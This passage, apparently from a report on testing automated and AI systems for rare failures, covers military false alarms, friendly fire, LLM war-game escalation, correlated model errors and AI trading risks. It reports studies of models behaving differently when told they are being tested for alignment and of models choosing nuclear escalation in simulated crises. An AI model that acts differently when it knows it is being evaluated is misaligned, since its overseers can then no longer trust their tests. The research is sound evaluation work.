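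The city and the company should agree on pass marks before the tests, for example that no car blocks an emergency route for more than two minutes. They should repeat the tests when the fleet grows or the software changes. They also need to decide where the cars will go in an emergency. Sending hundreds of them back to their depots after an earthquake could fill the roads that ambulances need, and some might arrive to find the depot has no power. It may be better for each car to take its passenger somewhere safe nearby, park off the main routes and leave its doors and controls accessible to emergency workers.

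## Judging military systems before a war

A military system has to work against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses and creates the conditions in which it fails, whereas nobody designs an earthquake to defeat a robotaxi service. Testers also see little real combat in peacetime, so most of their data come from exercises in which their own side plays the enemy. Past failures are hard to study because governments keep the records secret. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) found almost no official documents on Soviet accidents and had to rely mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

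An enemy can turn a rare weakness into a common one. If a program that recognises vehicles in drone video often misses tanks under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who discovers this can cover every tank with it. Measuring worst-group error would expose the weakness only if the testers had thought of that disguise. An enemy may also keep a new disguise or jammer hidden until the war starts.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

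Two older cases show how military automation can fail in conditions its designers did not prepare it for. Neither involved machine learning.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

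The designers had not foreseen a particular alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite. As Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun lined up with a satellite and a missile field in Montana, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight like mirrors. This reconstruction is partly a guess, but it fits the Soviet inquiry's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

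Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual image did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than five missiles, and that the new system was unreliable, so he reported the alert as a false alarm.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. If commanders had believed the alarm, at that stage they would at most have sent a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to be transmitted later. Petrov was not unusual in doubting the machines. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to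 go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Then

chance that an alarm is real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

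If the chance of an attack were one in a million each day, most alarms would be false even from a warning system that detected 99% of attacks and gave a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Detecting every attack would barely change that percentage, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 9%.

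| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, with false alarms on 1 day in 10,000 | Alarm is real, with false alarms on 1 day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

The same alarm is much more likely to be real during a serious crisis, but other evidence can still make it unlikely. If an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance that day and false alarms are rare, an alarm is 91% likely to be real. If false alarms are also a hundred times as likely as real attacks to show only five missiles, an officer who sees five should lower that probability to 9%.

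A learned detector could badly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. If its developer trained it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days, it would learn that half of all days bring an attack. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would report 99.99% confidence in alarms of which only 1% are real.

Tests cannot establish how such a system would perform in a real attack. Nobody has observed a large nuclear missile attack, so any figure for its daily probability is a judgement. Testers can measure detection on trial launches and simulations, but a real enemy may use decoys and jamming they have never seen. The false-alarm rate is measurable in principle, but by the 3/*n* rule it would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one per 10,000 days. Most of those days would not test the system against the alignment that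 caused the 1983 alarm.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

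Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles that arrived. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study (Hawley, 2007), reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, were mistaken shootdowns. The share was that high even though only about one in 20,000 coalition flights was mistakenly shot down. Enemy aircraft were known to be rare. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing argued that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British.

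The crews did not correct the machine's mistakes. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. It had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had faded, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The battery that shot down the Tornado was working alone because parts of its communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal reported that the battery's newly trained crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British inquiry also suspected that the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without the aircrew noticing.

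Peacetime testing had found the main weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the classification problem and that crew training and procedures did not reflect the warnings. A buyer should therefore ask how many failures occurred in testing and what the developer and the army did about each one. Outsiders cannot fully check the lessons of 2003 because the Defense Science Board's complete report is secret.

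### Battlefield AI and manufacturers' claims

Telling aircraft from missiles in combat remains difficult. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts how a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. Both pilots ejected safely. The incident is evidence that this problem persists, but it does not show how well machine learning handles it.

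Machine learning can take over some of a drone's tasks when jamming disrupts them. If the drone loses satellite navigation, it can compare the ground below with stored images, and if it loses its radio link, it can steer towards a target it recognises. But snow or shelling may change the ground, and the enemy may disguise its vehicles or bring in new ones.

Buyers can't verify a manufacturer's hit rate for such a drone without the records, and jamming can inflate it. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, jamming cuts off the video from 50 of them, and 40 of the other 50 hit their targets. The manufacturer can truthfully report that 80% of recorded attacks succeeded, but if all the unrecorded drones missed, the real rate was 40%. A buyer needs the number launched, the results under each level of jamming, and separate figures for the weeks after the enemy changed its methods. For a fair comparison,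 the buyer also needs results for human-piloted drones on the same part of the front in the same weeks.

### Crises simulated with language models

Armed forces are also considering using large language models as advisers. Real crises are too rare to test the models on, so researchers have them play war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models in simulations where one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Each model ran ten times in each of three opening scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up 0.13–0.21% of GPT-3.5's choices and 0.14–0.20% of Llama-2-Chat's. The highest of these rates amounts to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per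 14-day simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear action about 7% of the time.

Newer models have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

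| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Random accidents built into the game caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by escalating choices that were already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

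Models choose nuclear options much less often when they answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the questions about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers for ERNIE 4.5 and 23% for GLM-4.7, the lowest and highest shares. Five identical runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked a model only once would not see this inconsistency.

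The design of a game may affect escalation as much as the model does. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and the AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used these weapons only when that side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list as Payne's did, so the cause remains uncertain.

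### What a game can reveal about conduct in war

A model may look more peaceful in a safety test than it would be in use if the prompt reveals that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Adding a sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 of the 20 with it.

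In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

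*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that models are rarely compared with people. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier game about a conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But human players are an imperfect standard, because war games also encourage people to act more readily than they would in reality.

A war game can show that a failure is possible and which changes make it more likely. It cannot give the failure rate in war, because nobody knows how often its scenarios will occur or whether the model will respond to a real crisis the same way. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that open-ended war games can serve as stress tests for AI advisers but cannot replace a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. An army could take the exact system it plans to use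 and run one crisis many times, changing only the deadline, the country or the wording. If the advice switches between restraint and attack, the army has good reason not to rely on it. Steady advice would be only weak evidence of safety, since a model can also be consistently wrong.

### When automation reduces error

People in war are often tired, frightened and short of time. Rivera and colleagues list the usual arguments for AI: it can process more information, decide faster and be less emotional. Patriot's record against missiles supports the argument for speed, although its software was not AI in the modern sense. Requiring a person to approve every shot might have saved the two aircraft, but it might also have let missiles through.

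Suppose human approval would have prevented both shootdowns but let through one missile in nine. In Iraq, that would have saved two aircraft but allowed one missile strike. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, it would save two aircraft but allow 100 missile strikes, and automatic fire would probably be the better choice. The right setting depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft, so crews need to be able to change it during the war. After the F/A-18 was lost, American commanders barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

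The evidence of steadiness under pressure is weaker for language models. They do not tire, but a description of pressure can change their answers, as GPT-5.2's games with deadlines suggest. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate at which three of the eight models chose nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points. Those tests had no human participants, so they cannot show whether officers would do better. An army could find out by giving the same briefings to the model and to duty officers, testing the officers once when rested and once at the end of a night shift.

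## Checking whether separately built systems fail together

An army that doubts one AI adviser could consult three, from different companies, and act only when they agree. Hospitals, grid operators and banks follow the same idea when they buy a second system as a backup. Redundancy works well only if the systems fail at different times. But systems from different builders may have learned from the same data by the same methods, and may run on one supplier's computers. Even if they share none of this, a single event can be new to all of them. When one cause makes several systems fail at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

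### How one shock defeats several systems

Suppose a shock affects 0.5% of cases. Each of two systems fails in 80% of the shock cases and 0.6% of the ordinary ones, so each fails about 1% of the time overall:

0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00997

If the failures were independent, both systems would fail in 0.00997², or about 0.01%, of cases. The true rate is

0.005 × 0.8² + 0.995 × 0.006² ≈ 0.0032

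or about 0.32%, some 33 times as high. Almost 99% of these joint failures happen during the shock. Adding more systems of the same kind helps surprisingly little.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.16% |

The systems in this example fail together only because the shock makes each of them likely to fail. They do not affect each other or share a faulty component.

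### Programs written separately

The classic experiment on this question is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each used the same specification to write a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%, and six never failed.

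If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. Several students had made equivalent mistakes in handling the same awkward geometry.

Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Professional teams might have caught some of the shared mistakes, but the experiment shows that programs written separately can still fail together.

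### Shared errors in language models

Large language models have more in common than those students did, because many are trained on overlapping web text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models gave the same wrong answer in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

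Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which matters for a majority vote. The usefulness of a backup that takes over when the first system fails depends instead on how often both are wrong at the same time. Models may also agree on a wrong answer because it is more tempting than the others. Some answer keys contain mistakes, and two models that answer such a question correctly would count as sharing an error, which may explain part of the pattern among accurate models. The study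 used exam questions, so it does not show how the overlap changes in a crisis.

The overlap also weakens the common safeguard of using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because some applicants are less suited to the job.

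### How to measure dependence

To find out whether two systems fail together, the tester runs both on the same cases, records which of them failed on each, and sorts the cases into ordinary and stressed ones. For each group,

expected joint failures = (failures of A × failures of B) ÷ number of cases

The tester then compares this number with the joint failures that occurred. In the shared-shock example, 100,000 cases would give roughly these counts.

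| Cases | Number | Failures of each system | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,500 | 597 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Shock | 500 | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| All | 100,000 | 997 | 9.9 | 324 |

The systems' failures look independent within each condition, and the dependence appears only when the tester pools the results from all conditions. A tester who had only ordinary cases would estimate a joint failure rate of 0.0036%, which is about 90 times too low. If the ordinary cases had produced 50 joint failures instead of 4, the systems would probably share a bug or tend to fail on the same difficult cases, as the students' programs did.

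In stressed cases, the ratio of observed joint failures to those expected if the systems failed independently can be low even when the systems always fail together. If each system fails in 80% of cases during a shock, for example, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. The tester should therefore report the joint failure rate itself, which in this example would be 80% if the systems always failed together and 64% if they failed independently. The tester should also report the number of shocks as well as the number of cases, because 500 cases from one storm only show how the systems perform in that storm.

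For forecasts, the direction of the error matters too, since a forecast that is too high partly cancels one that is too low. If each of *n* forecasts has error variance *σ*², and the errors of each pair have correlation *ρ*, then

variance of the average forecast's error = *σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error by 56% when the correlation between their errors is 0.1, but by only 9% when it is 0.8. If the correlation rose this much in a crisis, averaging would lose most of its benefit when people most need accurate forecasts.

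The pandemic forecasts described earlier suggest that separately built systems do fail together. Their ranges missed the actual outcomes so often while COVID-19 cases were rising that many teams must have been wrong at the same time.

### When trading spreads the shock

Financial markets add feedback to a shared shock, because each firm's response changes the prices the others face. In August 2007, many hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suffered record losses within a few days, although the overall stock market had hardly fallen when the losses began. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so for *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they ran a simple strategy of the same general kind on market data, buying shares that had just done badly and selling those that had just done well. The strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August, without any borrowing,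 and gained 5.92% on 10 August.

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its sales caused losses at other funds with similar holdings, which then sold as well. The quick rebound supports this explanation, since price drops caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed in a day.

An invented example shows how borrowing drives the process. A fund has $100 million of its own money and holds $800 million of shares, the most its lenders allow at a ratio of 8 to 1. If prices fall by 2%, the fund loses $16 million. It then has $84 million of its own money, enough to hold only $672 million of shares. Its shares are now worth $784 million, so it must sell $112 million. Suppose every $100 million of sales lowers prices by another 0.5%. One fund's sales then cause a further fall of 0.56%. Five funds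 with the same shares would sell $560 million and cause a further fall of 2.8%, more than the original 2%. That would force an even larger round of sales, even though each fund is obeying a sensible limit on its own risk.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 took only minutes. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program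 sold faster even though few real buyers remained.

Many other automated traders stopped trading as a precaution, which removed still more buyers, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. How much the selling program contributed remains disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that day.

Neither event involved today's AI agents, and crowded trades do not always end so badly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When some funds cut their positions, the sales seem to have helped push up French borrowing costs, but little of the disturbance spread to other markets.

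### Warnings about AI traders

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that firms with advanced AI trading strategies could take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, amplifying a shock. It also said that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, added that AI agents could make markets more volatile if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if they have drifted from their original objectives.

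Both warnings concern what could happen if AI use grows. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee told MPs in October 2025 that AI in markets did not yet pose a systemic risk. But adoption is growing. In an October survey reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46% of responding financial firms had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

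### Language models in a herding game

A US Federal Reserve study provides contrary evidence. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four language models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in London for an earlier study. In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight players each receive a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. They trade one at a time, and everyone sees each trade and the new price. Players herd if they ignore their own signal and copy the majority.

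In one version of the game, following one's own signal is always best. In the other, the price reacts slowly to trades, so copying others is sometimes better.

| Behaviour | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Own signal always best: followed it | 46% | 61% |
| Own signal always best: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Copying can pay: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Copying can pay: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

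The models never herded in either version. The 9% who disregarded their signal were all trading against the majority.

Part of this independence was a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from their own signal and ignored what the other trades had revealed. After four sales had pushed the price down to about 16, one model received a bad signal and bought anyway, because it still valued the asset at 30. Once the researchers told the models when copying would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A bank that tunes its models for profit may also make them herd more.

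Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and the instructions stated this clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet played about as well as before. If a crisis changed what a familiar signal meant, every firm using the weaker model could make the same mistake at once.

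### Why the game does not settle the matter

The game gives each player a separately drawn signal, which removes the danger that the Bank of England describes. The chance that all eight signals are wrong is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. If all eight players received the same signal from one data feed, that chance would be 30%. Players who followed a wrong shared signal would all make the same wrong trade, yet they would count as perfectly rational in the game. The funds of August 2007 were probably in this position. Similar models and data had already led them to similar shares, without any need to copy each other.

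The game also has no borrowing, so nobody has to sell to meet a lender's demand. Each player trades one unit at a price set by a formula, so buyers cannot disappear as they did in 2010. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the effects of many firms using the same model, and they call the implications for real markets speculative. Their result is good evidence against the fear that language models will imitate a crowd more readily than people do, but it does not address shared data or forced sales.

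More realistic simulations are starting to appear. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) placed language models in a simulated stock market with a working order book and found that they consistently followed their assigned strategies. If real agents do the same, how similarly they act will depend heavily on how similar their instructions are. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how AI speculators with good information could also coordinate deliberately to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

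The Bank of England's simulations could provide better evidence. The Bank told MPs in April 2026 that it would test for herding that could worsen a selloff, according to Insurance Journal (2026). *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with rule-based managers. It aims to find out which conditions make decisions more or less correlated. The project was still under way in late November 2026 and had published no results, so the warnings still rest on reasoning and on episodes that predate these models.

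### Choosing a backup that fails differently

In the shared-shock example, removing every ordinary failure from both systems would leave the joint failure rate at 0.32%. Suppose the buyer instead replaces one system with another that fails in 3% of ordinary cases but only 20% of shock cases. The new system fails about three times as often overall as the one it replaces, yet the joint failure rate drops to 0.10%. The two systems with the best accuracy scores can therefore fail together more often than a good system and a mediocre one that fails in different conditions.

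Different training data can produce such a pair if one set includes events like the shock, but no choice of data helps with an event that is missing from every record. Systems bought from two companies may still share training data, as learned weather models from several developers do with ERA5. The buyer needs to ask each supplier where its data came from and which crises it covers. Bank supervisors use the term "aggregate model risk" for a related concern about models that share data or assumptions.

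Different methods can help even then, because a physical equation or a person's knowledge of causes may still apply. Hurricane forecasters gained accuracy by averaging AI and conventional models, which tend to make different errors. Two kinds of AI also behaved differently in the simulated bank runs that Anand and colleagues studied. Still, the buyer has to check whether the systems behave differently under stress. Before the coldest morning of the 2021 Texas freeze, three learned weather models and a physics-based one all gave forecasts that were too warm.

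### Spare capacity and trading halts

Spare capacity works even when no one can predict which systems will fail. If the fund in the earlier example had borrowed less and held only $400 million of shares, a ratio of 4 to 1, the same 2% fall would have forced it to sell $24 million instead of $112 million. Five such funds would push prices down by another 0.6% instead of 2.8%, and the selling would soon fade. However, each fund would make half as much profit from its shares in every good year.

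For computer systems, spare capacity means a replacement that does not depend on the failed supplier. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers. Two AI systems that run on the same provider's computers can stop together, even if the systems are very different. Breeden asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022.

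Trading halts do little harm on ordinary days and are suited to failures caused by speed. In the flash crash, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and then recovered because buyers had time to return. A five-second pause would have done little in August 2007, when funds needed cash over several days and would have resumed selling afterwards. Breeden suggests that markets may need similar safeguards against faulty AI models, including kill switches that limit or stop trading across a whole market.

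A halt can also make selling worse if traders rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market on two of its first four days. The regulator said traders had sold because the market was nearing the price drop that triggers a halt. AI agents that learn this trigger could sell ahead of it faster than people do, so simulations of a halt should include agents that know its rules.

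## Choosing between a narrow predictive model and a general reasoning model

A narrow predictive model predicts one kind of quantity from one kind of data. Pairing it with a general reasoning model, such as a large language model, is one way to get two systems that fail differently, but a buyer who can have only one must choose between them. Time-series foundation models fall between the two. Developers train them on huge collections of number sequences, such as sales and traffic counts, and users can apply them to a new sequence without retraining. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that, unlike language models, they can't handle new kinds of problem.

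### The arguments on each side

A general model can use information that a narrow model can't take as input. The French electricity demand models needed lockdown data before they could adapt in 2020, but a language model can process a lockdown announcement the morning it is made. Its training data also includes accounts of earlier closures, and it can infer that empty offices use less power.

Narrow models can also keep applying a relation that no longer holds. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) tested a model that forecasts the American economy from many indicators. After interest rates rose in 2022, indicators such as the production of nondurable materials pointed to a recession that never came, and the part of the model that relied on them made several forecasts worse. But many economists expected a recession too, so a language model that had read their commentary might have made the same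 mistake.

One weakness of general models is that they depend on reports, which are often wrong early in a crisis. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested language models on events after their training data ended. News articles improved the models' forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others. The models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest news, and sometimes did not keep to the question's exact definition.

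General reasoning models can also produce plausible accounts that turn out to be wrong. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models during the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, using only the information available at each moment. The models often reasoned well about military posture and material constraints, but they at first predicted rapid containment and described a wider escalation only later.

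Speed also matters, because a language model needs time to write out its reasoning and even a time-series foundation model can be slow. In traffic tests in *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), one time-series foundation model processed about 15 sequences a second on a data-centre chip. At that rate, forecasting for all 716 road sensors in one region would take about 48 seconds, which is fine for planning traffic but far too slow for protecting a power line.

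### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

The most direct comparison between narrow and general systems comes from Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper. In their game, 50 investors own a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each redemption hurts those who stay. If *W* investors redeem,

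payoff from staying = [(50 − 1.25 × *W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)] × 2*θ*

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems and 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. Below 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above 0.77 it is always better to stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, as in a bank run.

The narrow players were simple algorithms that learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. They all came to redeem whenever *θ* was below about 0.56. The researchers then made the fund risky without changing the average payoff. Investors who stayed now received the full rate with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise. The algorithms began to redeem even when *θ* was well above 0.77.

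The cause was how the algorithms learned. After each round, an algorithm moved its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. At *θ* = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays, but five defaults in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The algorithm then mostly redeems, so it rarely gets the good payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a stove and avoids all stoves afterwards. Slower learning delayed the problem but did not remove its cause.

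The general players were copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, which received the rules in writing. The risk of default barely changed their choices because they compared average payoffs, and they calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable. They failed in the middle range, where some copies redeemed while others stayed. This happened because, despite having the same instructions, some assumed that the others would stay, some that they would play safe, and some that each was equally likely to do either. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ*, they all reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their behaviour matched the theory.

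A regulator could plan for the algorithms' failure, since it always leads to too many redemptions. The language models did less damage but were harder to predict. The researchers also gave them the exact rules, an advantage they would not have in a real crisis. Some copies recognised the version with private readings as a standard problem in game theory. The experiment is good evidence that a general model can reason about rare losses when someone has described the situation correctly, but much weaker evidence of how the model would cope with a run whose causes nobody understands yet. The experiment also had no human players for comparison.

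### Forecasting models trained on many series

Time-series foundation models do well on broad tests. In one set of results in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three of them had lower average errors than every conventional model listed. Their advantage over good specialised models is smaller. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine of them with eight standard financial models at predicting how much the prices of 50 assets would fluctuate. Six of the nine never beat a simple formula based on the past day, week and month. Only the smallest beat it at every horizon, and its day-ahead error score was just 1.6% lower. The worst foundation model's score was over 50% higher than the formula's, so the possible loss of accuracy from choosing a foundation model was much larger than the possible gain.

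These models seem to have learned something about crises. *time2time* (2025) copied statistics of a model's internal activity during a market crash into its processing of a calm period, and this pushed the forecast towards a crash. The internal pattern also reflected how severe different crashes had been. However, a model can represent crashes without recognizing when one is about to start.

The traffic study by Bishi and colleagues helps explain which changes these models can absorb. The models subtract the average of the recent readings, divide by their spread, make a forecast and then reverse both steps. For a forecaster *f* of this kind and any positive number *a*,

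*f*(*ax* + *b*) = *a* × *f*(*x*) + *b*

The two models tested remove changes in the level of traffic, so if all traffic halves, the forecast halves too and the percentage error stays the same. In 14 of 18 comparisons, the models did no worse after a shift than before it. But on weekends in one region, their error rose by as much as 29%, although this was the mildest of that region's three shifts by the usual measure. That measure mostly captured changes in level and ignored the order of the readings.

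The equation holds only if the recent readings and the future change in the same way. When a shock begins, the recent readings still reflect normal conditions even though the future will not. With 512 readings taken every 15 minutes, the model's input mixes old and new conditions for more than five days. A weekend is also a much milder change than a crisis. Models trained on the traffic data were more accurate than both foundation models, so an operator with good local records would have had little reason to switch.

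### Routine questions and surprising events

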